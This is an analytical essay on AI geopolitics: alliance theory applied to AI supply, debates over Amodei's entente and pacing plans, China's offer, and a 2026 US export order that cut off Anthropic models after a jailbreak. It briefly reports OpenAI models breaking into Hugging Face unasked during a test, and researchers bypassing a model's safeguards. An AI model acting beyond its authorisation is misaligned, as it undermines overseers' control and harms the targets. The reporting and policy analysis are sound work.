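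Schweller argues that a state's choice of side depends mainly on whether it is satisfied with its position. Satisfied states join the coalition defending the existing order, even when that coalition is already stronger, while dissatisfied states join a rising challenger. Some governments also join the side they expect to prevail, as many poor countries did with communism during the Cold War. If AI works the same way, the state expected to lead in 2035 could attract more followers than the one leading in 2026. Both sides would then have a reason to advertise their progress, which may help explain China Daily's claim of a 3 per cent gap.

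A supplier can cheaply reward many followers with AI models, but it can reward only a few with large data centres. An American company can sell the same model to forty countries at once, whereas Napoleon could give a province to only one ally. Compute is more like land, since a chip installed in Abu Dhabi is unavailable for a data centre in Athens.

On this theory, the border state would compare the American and Chinese offers. In December 2026 the American offer is better for difficult work, but the government might move towards China early if it expected Chinese models to win in the end.

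The historical evidence on gifts supports Walt. As Schweller reports, Walt found that superpower aid to the Middle East during the Cold War had "relatively little impact on alliance choices". However, a state that lost American weapons then could often get Soviet ones, whereas China can't now supply an equal to American frontier models. Access to those models may therefore be a stronger inducement than aid was, for as long as the American lead lasts.

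Leaders can also choose a patron to protect their own hold on power. According to Schweller, Steven David argues that rulers of fragile states often fear a coup or revolt more than an invasion, and will side with a hostile power if it helps them against enemies at home. David calls this omnibalancing. Such a ruler might choose an AI supplier for its surveillance tools, even if the country would be safer with a rival supplier.

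### Trading autonomy for security

Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, treats an alliance as an exchange of security and autonomy. He defines security as a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it already likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A great power usually has plenty of security, so a small state can offer it more autonomy in return for protection, for example by providing military bases or letting it influence the small state's foreign policy. Morrow argues that these unequal bargains last longer than alliances between equals, because the small state's bases are just as useful if it grows weaker and neither side needs to renegotiate. He tested his model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965.

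In an AI deal, the smaller state might offer a site with cheap electricity, a supply of germanium, or a promise to enforce American export controls in place of a military base. The supplier gains influence over policy, and the smaller state gets chips and models. Help in finding flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker does counts as security in Morrow's sense, but a faster tax office doesn't, so his model fits AI for defence better than AI for economic growth.

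As the border state grew more afraid of China, it would let Washington decide more of its policies. It might first agree to keep Chinese chips out of government data centres, and later out of the whole country. It would stop when the extra protection no longer justified the next concession.

Japan is a difficult case for this model. Miyaoka points out in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that Morrow's small state contributes only autonomy, whereas Japan has also contributed more and more security. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and its forces have supported American-led operations in the Indian Ocean and Iraq. Yet Japan did not regain its autonomy in return. The area of American bases barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards them mostly rose. This is only one case, but it suggests that the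 border state shouldn't count on regaining control over its policies once it can contribute its own chips or models. Junior allies seem to know this, since according to *With or without you* (2025), they accept some loss of autonomy but also try to limit their dependence on the patron.

### Abandonment and entrapment

A state that has chosen a patron still has two fears, which Snyder (1984) describes in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. Abandonment means that an ally fails to help when it should, and entrapment means that an ally drags the state into a conflict over interests it does not share. It is hard to reduce both fears at once. As Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain, a state that strongly supports its ally is less likely to lose it, but the ally may then take more risks. Holding the ally back reduces that danger but may drive the ally away.

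The partner that depends more on the alliance usually fears abandonment more. Snyder adds that the stronger partner also depends on the alliance indirectly, because even if it can defend itself without the weaker state, it doesn't want its rival to control that state. He also notes that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally but deters an enemy less than a firm one would. The Pax Silica signatories promised only to "endeavor" to provide access to AI, which leaves Washington plenty of bargaining power and gives its partners little reassurance.

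For the border state, abandonment would mean that its American suppliers withdrew their services, or served richer customers first when chips ran short. Entrapment could come through the data centres on its territory. The government could refuse to send troops to a war over Taiwan, but staying out would be harder if a data centre near its capital were already running software for the American military, since China might attack that data centre whatever the government said.

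Washington has the same two fears about its allies, but history gives it little reason to fear entrapment. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally and so dragged the United States into a war. One reason may be that the United States often attached conditions to its promises to prevent this. A small ally usually cannot impose such conditions on a large one.

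The theories disagree most clearly about what the border state would do if its circumstances changed.

| Theory | If China became much friendlier | If Chinese models overtook American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing (Walt) | It would loosen its ties with the United States | It would move closer to the United States, because China would be more dangerous |
| Bandwagoning for profit (Schweller) | It would stay for as long as American AI was better | It would move towards China |
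| Autonomy for security (Morrow) | It would let Washington decide less of its policy | It would accept more American control if American protection still worked |
| Abandonment and entrapment (Snyder) | It would worry more about entrapment and make vaguer promises | It would worry more about abandonment and seek firmer promises |

The last column matters a great deal to Washington. If the United States lost its lead in AI, Walt's theory implies that it could keep its frightened allies, while Schweller's implies that many of them would leave.

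The evidence from China's real neighbours is mixed so far. India, whose troops fought Chinese troops on their shared border in 2020, signed the Pax Silica Declaration, as Walt would expect. But Vietnam, which has its own dispute with China in the South China Sea, signed the WAICO agreement. Both governments gave up little by signing, so the signatures are not strong evidence of what they would do if they had to choose.

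### The argument for an entente

The best-known proposal for winning states over with AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he considers the consequences of AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he compares the effect of such AI on national power to gaining ten million citizens, each brilliant at everything.

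Amodei fears what an authoritarian government would do with such a system. His "current guess" at the best response is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chip-making machines. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Its rivals would become so isolated that they would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to compete.

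This works only if the democracies get a lead first. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also bases its case for democratic leadership on compute. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from this policy, but independent figures from Segal and Epoch AI also show American companies ahead.

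In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and minerals should matter so little. A model can design a better drone, but a country still has to build it, and China makes more of the parts than the United States does.

The lead also has to last. Amodei hopes his coalition can turn a temporary advantage into a durable one. The most plausible way is through AI that speeds up AI research, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. But Chinese developers have lagged by only about seven months on average, partly because they train on American models' answers. A seven-month lead would be enough to do this only if AI progress became extremely fast. Even the four-year American monopoly on atomic weapons, from 1945 to 1949, did not make the Soviet Union give up competing.

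Next, the coalition must share the benefits without giving away the capability. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to make weapons. But sharing civilian technology can still spread the capability. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. AI is easier to share safely in one respect, because a developer can offer answers from a closed model and keep the model itself. But a customer can use those answers to train a competing model, and a partner can use a model meant to find flaws in its own software to find them in anyone else's.

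Finally, the offer has to attract more states than the coalition's power frightens. Pax Silica's rapid growth in its first year suggests that many governments find American AI attractive. No coalition yet has overwhelming military superiority, so this growth shows less about how governments would react to one that did. Amodei had in mind that members would support democracy, but Washington has not been asking for that. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies whose place in the group depends on energy, money and supply chains.

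*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs article attacking Amodei, focuses on the fear. It says he ignores the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response, leaving both less safe. Whatever the coalition intends, China has a strong reason to feel threatened by an effort to block its access to chips and surpass its military. Amodei could reply that China would build military AI anyway. The objection is strong only if China would otherwise show some restraint, and nobody outside its government knows whether it would.

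Some of these requirements also conflict. If the coalition shares AI more widely, its rivals are likely to catch up sooner. But the longer it keeps its lead, the more its partners have to trust in its goodwill, which is the position Walt thinks states try hardest to avoid.

### Tegmark's reply

All of this assumes that the leaders can control what they build. The physicist Max Tegmark disputes that in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that if they build it before they can control it, everyone loses, whichever country's developers build it. He therefore calls the competition a suicide race and argues that the strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China.

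Tegmark proposes that each government set safety standards for AI, as governments do for medicines and aircraft. A company would have to show that it could control a system before releasing it. Countries could still get most of AI's benefits from what he calls tool AI, which is powerful at particular tasks but remains under human control. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, since neither wants to lose control to its own machines. They could then press other countries to do the same.

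Whether two rival governments would stop racing to build AGI without a treaty depends on what they believe. A leader who thought AGI would almost certainly escape control would stop, but one who put the chance at 5 per cent and thought coming second would be a disaster might keep racing. In that case, Tegmark's standards, which rely on each state's self-interest, would also need inspections.

Events since 2024 have made his worry harder to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in shows that a leading American company can lose control of its models during a test, though it doesn't prove that developers will fail to control more capable systems.

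### What Amodei changed in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of two developments that changed Amodei's own advice. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI across the industry. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

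- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

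In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly and isolate its rivals until they gave in, but by 2026 he wanted it to slow down and seek an agreement with them. He presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

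The lead now also gives a country time, since one that is seven months ahead can slow down by up to seven months before its rival catches up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Judging by the average gap, the American lead is too short for that, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a way to slow China down.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes this objection and thinks the problem is worse than Amodei does. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiation failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing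 to China. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic's own first step was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The group was unimpressed, estimating that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

China may not want the deal on offer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China to win a mutual one. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, objects to Amodei's tone. The writer doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and thinks this language could put off Western governments too. Others,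 including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think Amodei has already conceded too much.

Few of these writers ask how an agreement between Washington and Beijing would affect other states. Snyder's main historical example is the original Entente, between Britain, France and Russia before 1914. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, saw that the alignment was making Germany feel surrounded, but he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to reassure Berlin. Washington depends on its partners much less than Britain did, so it is freer to negotiate. The border state would have more to fear, because it could refuse Chinese chips at American request and then find that the United States had settled with China and no longer needed its help.

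### AI as a public good

China's government makes a different offer, aimed mainly at developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that every state has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other states back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, with more than 140 co-sponsors. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year later, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping has since called for AI to become a global public good.

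The argument behind these statements is that AI will drive economic growth, so countries without it will fall further behind. A few American companies control the best models, and the US government decides who may buy the best chips. On this view, states that have AI should therefore share it with those that don't, without attaching political conditions.

Some people in the Chinese industry hold a similar view. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Liu wants frontier AI to reach everyone openly and cheaply, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu's employer competes with both companies, just as Amodei's competes with DeepSeek.

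In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using. An open-weight model comes close, but the chips and electricity needed to run it do not, and China has few chips to spare. Although China's offer of open-weight models is meant for the poorest countries, it is therefore less useful to them than to countries that already have some computing capacity.

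China has not promised to keep releasing downloadable models. Its companies could keep future models closed if that became more profitable, and the models other countries had already downloaded would gradually fall behind newer ones.

The political slant of a model's answers is another concern. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and in 2025 US government testers found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The testers work for a rival government, but anyone can download the models and check the finding. Users can also retrain the models, as the American company Perplexity did that year to remove political censorship from a DeepSeek model. But criminals can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it once thousands of people have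 copied it.

China opposes the use of technology as a means of pressure, but it also uses it that way. It has postponed its licence rule for foreign-made magnets and has not renounced it.

A government can benefit from China's free models without believing that China is generous. China may get little loyalty in return, because a state that can download a model without joining an alliance doesn't have to give up autonomy to get it. China can still hope for goodwill, engineers who are used to its software, and a reputation for being less threatening. For the border state, free Chinese models are mainly useful in bargaining with the United States. The better those models become, the less control over its own policies the state has to give Washington in return for access to American ones.

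## What a supplier of AI can withdraw

A state that downloads a Chinese model to bargain with Washington assumes it could manage without its American supplier for a while. Whether it could depends on how it gets its AI. Dependence is the harm a state would suffer if a supplier withdrew, given the substitutes it could find in time. This includes the damage done before a substitute is working and the lasting loss if the substitute is worse. Suppose a tax office loses $1 million for every day without its AI model, needs ten days to switch, and then spends an extra $5 million a year because the new model is weaker. It would lose about $15 million in the first year. If it had tested the weaker model in advance and could switch to it within a day, it would lose about $6 million. Market share is therefore a poor measure of dependence, because the office could have bought all its AI from one supplier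 in both cases.

### Hubs and the states that control them

In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a state can turn other states' dependence into power. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell. It can also deny others access to the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

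One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' messages about international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state with a hub on its territory has this power only if it also has effective jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic institutions and norms that let it use the hub against others. In their other case, the internet, American intelligence agencies could read a great deal of foreign traffic because it passed through American companies, but the US government had no comparable legal means of cutting foreigners off.

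An AI supplier's customers depend less on each other's choices than SWIFT's do. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival network with better software would be nearly useless at first. But a ministry in Peru gains little when a ministry in Norway uses the same AI model, and it could switch by itself if it found an equally good one. AI suppliers can see more than SWIFT, however, because users give a closed model their source code, draft laws and medical records, while SWIFT carries only financial messages. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customers' data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. An American company therefore holds a month of its foreign customers' requests, which an American court could order it to hand over.

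How much a supplier can withdraw, and how quickly, depends mostly on what the customer physically holds.

| How a state gets its AI | What the supplier can withdraw | How fast | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model used over the internet | All use of the model | Hours | Past answers, and access to other models |
| Rented chips abroad | Compute, and perhaps stored data | Hours to weeks | Models and data it has copied elsewhere |
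| Chips it owns | New chips, spare parts and updates | Months to years | The chips, which slowly wear out |
| Downloaded open weights | Future versions | Months to years | The model, if it has chips to run it |

### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States has cut foreigners off from a closed model once. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to vetted organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two new versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners.

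Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He required the company, "until further notice", to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

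Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both were offline by midnight. Some customers may not have known they were using either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their sales platforms and coding tools were sending requests to Fable automatically.

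The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If that is right, Washington was denying its allies something they could get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

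### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
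- Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Section 744.22 is an odd basis for an order that treated Canadians and Chinese the same. A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use under export controls. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

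The government could reply that access amounts to export because a user can train a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology, though this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

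On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria, and whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later a customer with employees in Canada sued. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

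In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington had clear jurisdiction over the hub, but it was less clear that its institutions allowed it to use the hub this way. That doubt made no difference to foreign users in June, because a company facing criminal penalties obeys an order before contesting it, and the episode lasted 18 days, very little time for a lawsuit. A year-long cut-off would be much easier to challenge in court.

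Washington can also keep a model from foreigners without issuing an order. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Foreign customers had never had access to these models, so they did not lose any.

### How the government lifted the order

Also on 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed himself in a letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time",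 according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June the United States removed the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give the government early access to some future models and computing capacity for its tests. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

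None of these conditions concerned a foreign government, so an ally could not have done anything to get the models back sooner.

### What the allies lost

Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, but at first only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Australian security agencies, which had received a preview of Mythos two weeks before the ban, still had no access in early July, according to Information Age. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only around September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

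Britain did no better with Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic declined to submit the model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release but gave similar American organisations access, even though the institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos. By September no export control barred access, so this seems to have been the company's own decision. The institute later tested an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so Britain missed only one version.

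Several allied politicians took the June order as a warning about relying on American technology. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports both remarks. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who criticised the order, could not understand why an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China would ban the British from using American models.

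Tom's Hardware adds that the order stopped government and private projects worldwide, and that some customers no longer trust American models. This is probably overstated. Fable had been public for only three days, so few ministries could have relied on it yet, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Most foreign users therefore only had to use another good model for less than three weeks. Agencies that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost more. For everyone else, the order mattered mainly as a warning about models they might rely on later.

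### Rented chips

A cloud company can lock a customer out of rented chips almost as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable. In July 2025 Microsoft abruptly stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. A customer that loses rented chips keeps whatever it has copied elsewhere. An AI developer cut off while training a model would still have the latest copy saved elsewhere, but would need a similar number of chips from another supplier to finish.

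Chinese developers have the most to lose here. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in May 2026 guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy the best Nvidia chips without a licence, but it could rent chips that a Malaysian company owned.

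Washington has closed this gap in stages. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring applicants for some chip licences to list any remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies based there. The chips' buyers also had to screen their customers. The rule that took effect on 19 November goes further, requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

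The department seems to have avoided the legal problem with the Fable order by tying the licence to the chips, since nobody disputes that shipping a chip abroad is an export. The rule also puts much of the burden on companies in third countries. A Malaysian data-centre owner that can't get a licence may have to choose between its large Chinese customers and its supply of American chips. Until now the United States had mostly demanded exclusivity for chips, and the rule brings it closer to demanding exclusivity for compute as well.

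Chinese companies could still rent through intermediaries, and the owner of a data centre may not know who is really using an account. In December the rule was a few weeks old, too new to have shown much effect. If the rule works, the damage will appear slowly, as longer gaps between models, which Moonshot expects.

### Chips a state owns

A supplier can't take back chips that are already in a state's own building. It can refuse to send new chips, spare parts and software updates, but the existing chips would take years to wear out. When the American company Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded about 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. Even if all of these had been permanent, Meta would have lost only about 9 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, a state with no spare parts would still have more than two thirds of its chips working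 after four years.

A state cut off from new chips would fall behind other states faster than its existing chips failed. If new chips doubled in performance every two years, then after four years the state's surviving chips would do about a sixth of the work of a full set of new ones.

Suppliers would have much more power if they could control chips remotely. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to include location verification. Location verification would not switch a chip off, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, but Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors. If a chip had to renew its licence over the internet, the supplier could disable it almost as easily as it could cut off access to a closed model, so owning the chip would give the buyer little protection.

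### What downloads measure

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a state that has downloaded it. But download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, and a worse guide to dependence. Chinese models' lead over American ones in Hugging Face downloads is therefore weak evidence that much of the world has protected itself against an American cut-off.

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files. A company whose test server downloads a model every night adds 365 to the count each year, while a ministry that downloads it once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. Small models, which hobbyists can run on a laptop, can gather more downloads than large ones that do far more work. The counts don't show where users live or whether any work for a government, and they leave out customers of closed models, who don't download the model.

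The figures do show that many engineers have tried Chinese models. This reduces dependence because they could switch to one quickly. A backup can be valuable even if a company never uses it. After the June order, companies rushed to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, according to Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted by Tom's Hardware.

A backup model still needs hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs about a terabyte of memory to run. One of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141 gigabytes, so a ministry would need at least eight of them, and many more to serve thousands of officials at once. A state without enough chips would have to rent them, probably from an American cloud company, and would then still depend on American compute even if it had downloaded a Chinese model.

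A model that no longer gets updates also falls behind newer ones. It would translate documents as well next year as it does now, but it would protect a power grid less well, because attackers would have newer models. A state that starts the usual seven months behind the frontier would be 19 months behind after a year without new versions.

Beijing could cause such a delay by keeping its best models at home. In 2020 it put certain recommendation algorithms on its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of the video app TikTok, and it could add model weights to the list. But foreign users would keep the versions they already had, so the restriction would take months to hurt them.

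### Distillation

Distillation also limits what a supplier can withdraw, because customers with access to a closed model can train their own model on its answers, and they keep that model if their access ends. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student.

Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step, the teacher gives every possible next token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and the student gives it a probability *q*ᵢ. With full access to the teacher, a developer would adjust the student to minimise

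−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Customers of a closed model usually see only the token the teacher chose. The developer then treats that token as having a probability of 1 and the rest as 0, so the formula reduces to −log *q* for the chosen token. This is the same calculation that developers use to train a model on ordinary text. Each answer therefore carries less information than it would with full access, but any paying customer can collect millions of answers.

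Anthropic has often accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. Cutting them off would make their next models harder to train, as Z.AI has found with GLM-5.5, though their existing models would keep what they had learned. A third country that relies on Chinese open-weight models therefore depends indirectly on American ones. It is hard to say how much, because Chinese developers also make their own advances and few publish exactly what they trained on.

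A ban on foreign users would stop distillation only if companies could tell who their users were. In June Anthropic couldn't.

### Whether blocs could split the AI stack

Rival blocs may be able to divide hardware between them but not models. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can track goods by serial number. A model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and mostly failed.

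But Washington made Fable unavailable worldwide in one evening without stopping any shipments. It could do this because Fable ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so those data centres were a physical chokepoint too. Hardware has also been harder to divide than the argument suggests, because Chinese companies spent years renting the chips they could not buy.

Whether a supplier can withdraw AI from a state depends largely on whether it still holds what it provides. Closed models and rented chips are fairly easy to split between blocs, because the supplier can refuse service at any time. Chips that a state owns and model weights that it has downloaded are out of the supplier's reach. The state can copy the weights itself, but it needs a factory to get more chips, and few factories make good ones.

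Even a split in closed models would be incomplete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already decline to serve users in mainland China, yet Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers. A bloc could also try to keep open-weight models out by banning their use. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. Such a ban is easy to enforce in a ministry but almost impossible in a start-up, so a bloc's companies might use both sides' models even if its governments used only one side's.

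### When a threat to cut off access works

A threat of withdrawal is most likely to keep a partner cooperating if the partner knows what the supplier wants, expects to keep its access if it complies, and has no good substitute. The June order was not aimed at changing allies' behaviour, and allies learned from it that they could lose access whatever they did. That gave them a reason to prepare for losing it.

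Suppose that losing American AI would cost a state $1 billion, and that keeping its own chips and a tested open-weight model would halve the loss. If the state puts the chance of a cut-off at 1 per cent a year, the backup is worth $5 million a year. At 10 per cent, it is worth $50 million. Giving up American AI altogether would still be foolish, because it would make the loss certain.

So far the allies have behaved much as this calculation suggests. They talked about diversifying but also asked for more American AI. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced American models that same month. On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, American officials announced that Germany, the Netherlands and others had joined Pax Silica. Joining committed them to very little, but they would hardly have signed if they had given up on the United States as a supplier.

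A threat to cut off supply weakens over time if buyers can develop alternatives. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan bought about 90 per cent of its rare earths from China. In response, Japan invested in Australian supply, but a decade later it still bought around 60 per cent from China. Buyers can adopt an open-weight model much faster than they can build a mine, but replacing American chips would probably take longer.

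Exclusivity makes the bargain harder for a partner to accept. The draft American letter described in August is at least clear, since it would tell Pax Silica members not to join China's framework. But a state that gives up Chinese technology to keep its access to American AI also loses its best substitute, which would make Washington's next threat stronger. A government that expects more demands has good reason to refuse the first while it still has an alternative.

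The US government could make its partners less nervous by limiting its power to cut them off. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for controlling frontier models, and Anthropic has asked for something similar. A guaranteed notice period would help allies even more. With 90 days' notice, a Canadian hospital testing Fable on 12 June would have had until 10 September to find another model. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, attackers could also have used it during those 90 days.

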